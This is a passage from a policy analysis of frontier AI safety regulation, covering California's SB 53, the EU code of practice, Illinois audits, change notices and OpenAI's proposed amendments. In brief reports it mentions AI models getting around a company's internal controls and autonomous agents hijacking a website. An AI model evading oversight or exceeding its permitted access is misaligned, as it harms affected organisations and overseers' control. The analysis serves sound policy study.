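SB 53 gives developers ten topics to cover. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about what signatories must write. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the EU's AI Act still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Signing the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet these requirements.

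A signatory's framework must include:

- four named dangers, whatever the developer thinks of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control
- measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the developer's model has not reached
- an estimate of when the developer expects to have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far
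- an account of whether outsiders, including governments, can influence the decision to go ahead

Content requirements seem to change what firms cover. OpenAI's compliance document, which it wrote partly for the EU, covers all four dangers, while its voluntary policy has no category for the last two.

Other parts of the code come closer to setting minimum requirements. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The five-day rule seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face better than any of SB 53's incident categories do,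 although it is less clear how the code applies to a model that was never on the European market.

The European Commission has had full enforcement powers over these developers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The fine is for breaking the AI Act, so a developer can't avoid it by writing a lenient framework.

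The code still lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, within whatever limits the Commission is willing to enforce. The AI Office receives the full framework and an explanation of every update, while the public gets only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore revise its framework without announcing the change publicly, even after explaining it fully to the AI Office.

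### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law, SB 315, otherwise follows the same core template as California's and New York's. California's legislature had dropped audits from SB 53, but the Illinois bill passed easily, by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

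Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, the duty to publish and follow a framework and the duty to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028. The audit then works as follows:

1. The developer hires a third party with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
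2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

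The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The right of access is probably the most valuable part. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An Illinois auditor could demand evidence on both if the company had made promises about them in its framework.

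#### Auditing a vague promise

The law firm Akerman points out that SB 315 does not, on its face, let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so the audit can be no stricter than that framework. If a developer promises "appropriate testing" and runs one automated test, the auditor has little basis for reporting a deviation. The word "substantially" makes a deviation even harder to establish.

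Audits could even encourage vague wording. In the earlier invented model, the firm switched to vague text once a breach cost more than $30 million. If an audit raises the chance of proving a breach from 50% to 90%, but only for clear text, the firm switches at about $17 million. Below that point it still writes clearly but promises less. If a breach costs $10 million, for example, the firm's best strictness falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The audit may also help the firm find and fix its own failures. If that halves the risk of a breach, the switching point rises to about $33 million, slightly higher than without an audit.

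Illinois partly deals with vague commitments by requiring the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, however the commitments are worded. The auditor must also describe its methods, so it may have to explain how it interpreted "appropriate". A developer that accepted this interpretation one year would find it awkward to dispute it the next.

Auditors could also judge a vague promise against an outside standard, and California has taken some steps towards this. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the law sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations and working groups to identify AI safety standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits covered by state law. Neither law requires frontier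 developers to be audited. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

An Illinois audit report could help California prove a breach if a developer used the same framework in both states, but it would help little if the developer wrote a separate one for Illinois. CSIS found that states and countries disagree about definitions and scope, which gives firms an ordinary reason to write separate frameworks.

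### Listing each change and giving notice

A less demanding addition would require a developer to list every material change to its commitments, with the old wording, the new wording, whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and the reason for it. An entry might read, "Outside testing before release was 14 days and is now 7. This weakens the commitment. We made the change because the laboratory's new method takes half as long."

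The label matters because developers have often described a change without saying clearly that it weakened a commitment, as Zhu found by comparing framework versions. A developer would need at least four labels: stronger, weaker, mixed and unclear. The Attorney General could then use SB 53's ban on misleading statements to challenge a developer that labelled a weaker safeguard "stronger", which is much easier than challenging a vague justification.

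A good version of the duty would close a few other gaps:

- It would require developers to keep old versions online, so that readers can check the list.
- It would cover published reinterpretations, such as OpenAI's in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.
- It would cover a developer's voluntary safety policy. Otherwise the developer could move a promise out of its compliance document, list it as "relocated", and later delete it from the voluntary one without telling anybody.

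The last of these might lead a firm to have no voluntary policy. The rest of the duty would add very little work, because someone at the company already has to decide what to change and why. The duty would give critics, customers and employees the same facts to argue about, though a firm could still weaken its framework.

Timing needs a separate rule. SB 53 appears to let a developer publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, so even a perfect list could come too late to affect a release. A law could require publication 30 days *before* a change takes effect. That would stop a developer from changing a rule as soon as it became inconvenient, and would give staff and regulators time to object. Michigan's Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement on employers, who had to give reasonable notice before withdrawing promises of job security.

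A waiting period also delays improvements, and a developer that finds a better test should not have to use the old one for another month. The law could exempt changes that only strengthen a framework, and let a developer make changes immediately in an emergency if it explained them within a few days. Both exceptions depend on developers labeling their changes honestly, which is another reason to combine notice with a list.

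### Asking the regulator first

SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change but sets no standard for the justification. A stricter law could let a regulator reject a change that weakens the rules unless the developer gave an acceptable reason, such as evidence that a test no longer worked or that another safeguard provided the same protection.

The regulator would face hard decisions about which reasons for dropping a commitment to accept. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that its competitors would carry on anyway. If the regulator accepted this reason, it would have to accept it from every company, and the rule would then block very little. If it rejected the reason, it might hold one careful company to a promise that none of its rivals had made.

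Other developers would see that commitments are hard to withdraw and would promise less in their first frameworks. The rule would therefore protect existing commitments but discourage new ones. A legislature could soften this effect by letting developers mark a commitment as a trial with a fixed end date.

#### Binding corporate rules

Requiring a regulator to approve a company's rules before they take effect, as Braithwaite proposed in 1982, would also prevent a weak first version. European data protection law already uses prior approval. Companies may not freely send personal data to countries whose laws the EU has not judged adequate. A multinational group may still send data to these countries within the group if it writes its own privacy rules, called binding corporate rules, and a regulator approves them.

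The group submits its draft to one national data protection authority. Other authorities comment, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, and the first authority approves the draft or sends it back. The General Data Protection Regulation lists what the rules must contain, including staff training, complaint handling, audits and a procedure for recording changes. People whose data the group holds must be able to enforce the rules themselves, and a group member in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside it.

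Besides minimum requirements and audits, the system requires groups to report rule changes to the regulator. Under the board's guidance, a group reports ordinary changes once a year. If a change might reduce protection, the group must report it in advance and explain the reason for it. The authorities then decide whether the rules need a new approval.

Having authorities approve companies' privacy rules works for three reasons, not all of which apply to AI. First, the authorities can compare a draft with detailed privacy law, whereas an AI regulator would have no equally settled standard for a safe model. Second, companies want the approval because it makes their data transfers easier, and those that don't want it can use standard contract terms instead. Third, privacy rules change slowly enough for an approval process that commonly takes a year or more, whereas Anthropic revised its voluntary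 safety policy four times between April and July 2026.

Approval can also give false reassurance. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that companies sending data abroad had to check whether foreign surveillance laws undermined the protection they promised. Regulators also applied this to corporate groups whose data rules they had already approved. An AI developer whose approved framework proved inadequate would probably cite the approval in its defence.

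### Protecting firms that promise more

The other additions mostly make promises harder to weaken, but a legislature could also make strong promises less risky. It would set a minimum and apply the full penalty for breaching it. A developer that promised more and fell short would owe no penalty as long as it had met the minimum and publicly reported the departure within, say, 15 days.

This would remove much of the reason to promise less or keep two documents. In the invented model, the firm that faced a $50 million cost for each breach chose completely vague text with a strictness of 0.7. If the law set a floor at 0.6 and penalised only breaches of the floor, the firm's expected penalty would be $3 million whatever it wrote above that level. Vague wording would no longer save it money, so it would write clearly and choose full strictness.

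That result assumes customers would value the extra promises as much as before. They might not, because a firm could promise 14 days of testing, stop after seven and pay nothing. The duty to report the departure is therefore essential, and a firm that kept missing the same promise should lose the protection. The rule would also need to still allow deception claims, or firms could advertise promises they never meant to keep.

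SB 53's good-faith exemption does not provide this protection, because it covers only statements. Illinois "encouraged, but not required" developers to make disclosures that exceed industry best practice, but gave no protection to those that do.

### Five additions applied to one testing rule

An invented developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will spend 14 days testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The company wants to release a model on March 1. On February 10 it learns that the laboratory cannot start until March 10, so the test will end on March 23 and the earliest possible release is March 24. The executives ask their head of policy to fix the framework, and she prepares four drafts:

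- Draft A replaces the laboratory with three days of testing by the company's own staff.
- Draft B promises "appropriate testing before release".
- Draft C has the same text as Draft A, but the changelog says that the company has "streamlined its evaluation schedule".
- Draft D moves the 14-day promise to a voluntary policy. The compliance document says only that the company may use third parties.

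Under SB 53 as it stands, any of these would probably let the company release the model on March 1. If the company adopted the change on February 10, it would have until March 12 to publish and justify it.

A duty to list changes would rule out Draft C. The company would have to label the other drafts as weaker, but it could still release the model on March 1 and publish the list eleven days later. If the company also had to give 30 days' notice, it could announce the change on February 10 but not rely on it until March 12, still 12 days earlier than the original rule would allow.

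If a floor requiring seven days of outside testing were added, the laboratory would work from March 10 to March 16, and the company could release the model on March 17. None of the four drafts would allow an earlier release, because the floor applies regardless of the framework's wording.

An annual audit would come too late to affect the release, but it could reveal whether the executives had adopted the amendment on February 10 or had written it in April and backdated it. It would help little in deciding whether three days of in-house testing was "appropriate" under Draft B.

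With protection for extra promises, the company might have kept the 14-day promise instead of rewriting it, stopped the test after seven days and reported the departure. It would still have released the model on March 17, but the stricter rule would apply to the next model. The public would be adequately protected only if seven days is long enough to find the danger.

### The case against floors

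A legislature may have to choose a number before anyone knows the right one. Suppose a 2023 law had required developers to use the quick tests of biological knowledge then available. Anthropic's models later mostly passed those tests, but the results did not clearly show how dangerous the models were. The law would still have required companies to spend money running them, and some might have treated meeting the legal minimum as proof that they had done enough.

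A floor can also apply to the wrong models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it set stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua. SB 53 also uses a size threshold, but covering the wrong models does less harm because the law mostly requires information. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* considers this a strength, but adds that the law's value will depend on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

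In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and the other writers argue that acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and public bodies checking the companies' claims. But they don't think the law is enough, and write that California will need better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that the government hears about serious incidents. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 state report on which much of SB 53 was based.

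Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It notes that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company finds that a model already in use poses one. ARI wants a federal agency with the power to set standards, starting with good practices that emerge from companies' own commitments, and to act quickly in an emergency. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law on ten principles and finds no more than partial alignment with any, partly because the law provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

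These positions conflict less than they seem to. Carnegie is mainly discussing how a state should start, while ARI is discussing what Congress should adopt. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a narrow law fairly easily. ARI notes that updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the need. A law that makes sense as a state experiment could therefore be a poor one to lock in for the whole country. Because federal law is so slow to change, ARI also wants an agency to set and revise detailed floors, rather than having Congress write them into the statute.

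The two differ mainly on how long it is safe to learn before setting a minimum, and recent events support ARI's position. SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence, but the Hugging Face attack became public because OpenAI disclosed it, not because the Act required a report. A state also cannot learn much from frameworks if it doesn't know whether companies follow them. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reports.

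That argument supports audits and record-keeping more than numerical safety limits. A legislature could require outside testing, advance notice and a named person responsible for each release without deciding which test is best or how capable a model may be. These requirements can still become outdated, but they depend less on unsettled science. The legislature could leave thresholds and test methods to an agency, give each standard an expiry date, and let developers use a different method if they show that it works at least as well. The main drawback is that somebody has to build an agency capable of making these judgments, and New York's new office is only getting started.

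Some companies also want firmer rules. In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would depend on what a model can do rather than how much computing power went into it.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

A month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. In its August 21 request, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

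Both proposals would require developers to monitor their models during testing, even if their frameworks did not promise it, and developers could not remove this duty by amending their frameworks. The requirement would have covered the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began. But developers could still weaken all their other commitments, and neither proposal would add an auditor or a rule about revisions.

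The proposed definition of a serious incident is also narrow. A model's conduct would count if it could bypass another organisation's security controls *and* compromise that organisation's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. An incident in May, in which autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website, might not qualify unless the agents could also have reached confidential data there. A narrow definition does save the state from sorting through trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

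California does not appear to have adopted either proposal. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left almost no time to write and pass an amendment. OpenAI supported the two auditing laws that Newsom signed on September 9, but they do not extend SB 53 as OpenAI had asked. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November. Another legislator will therefore have to take up any amendment in the session that opens in December.
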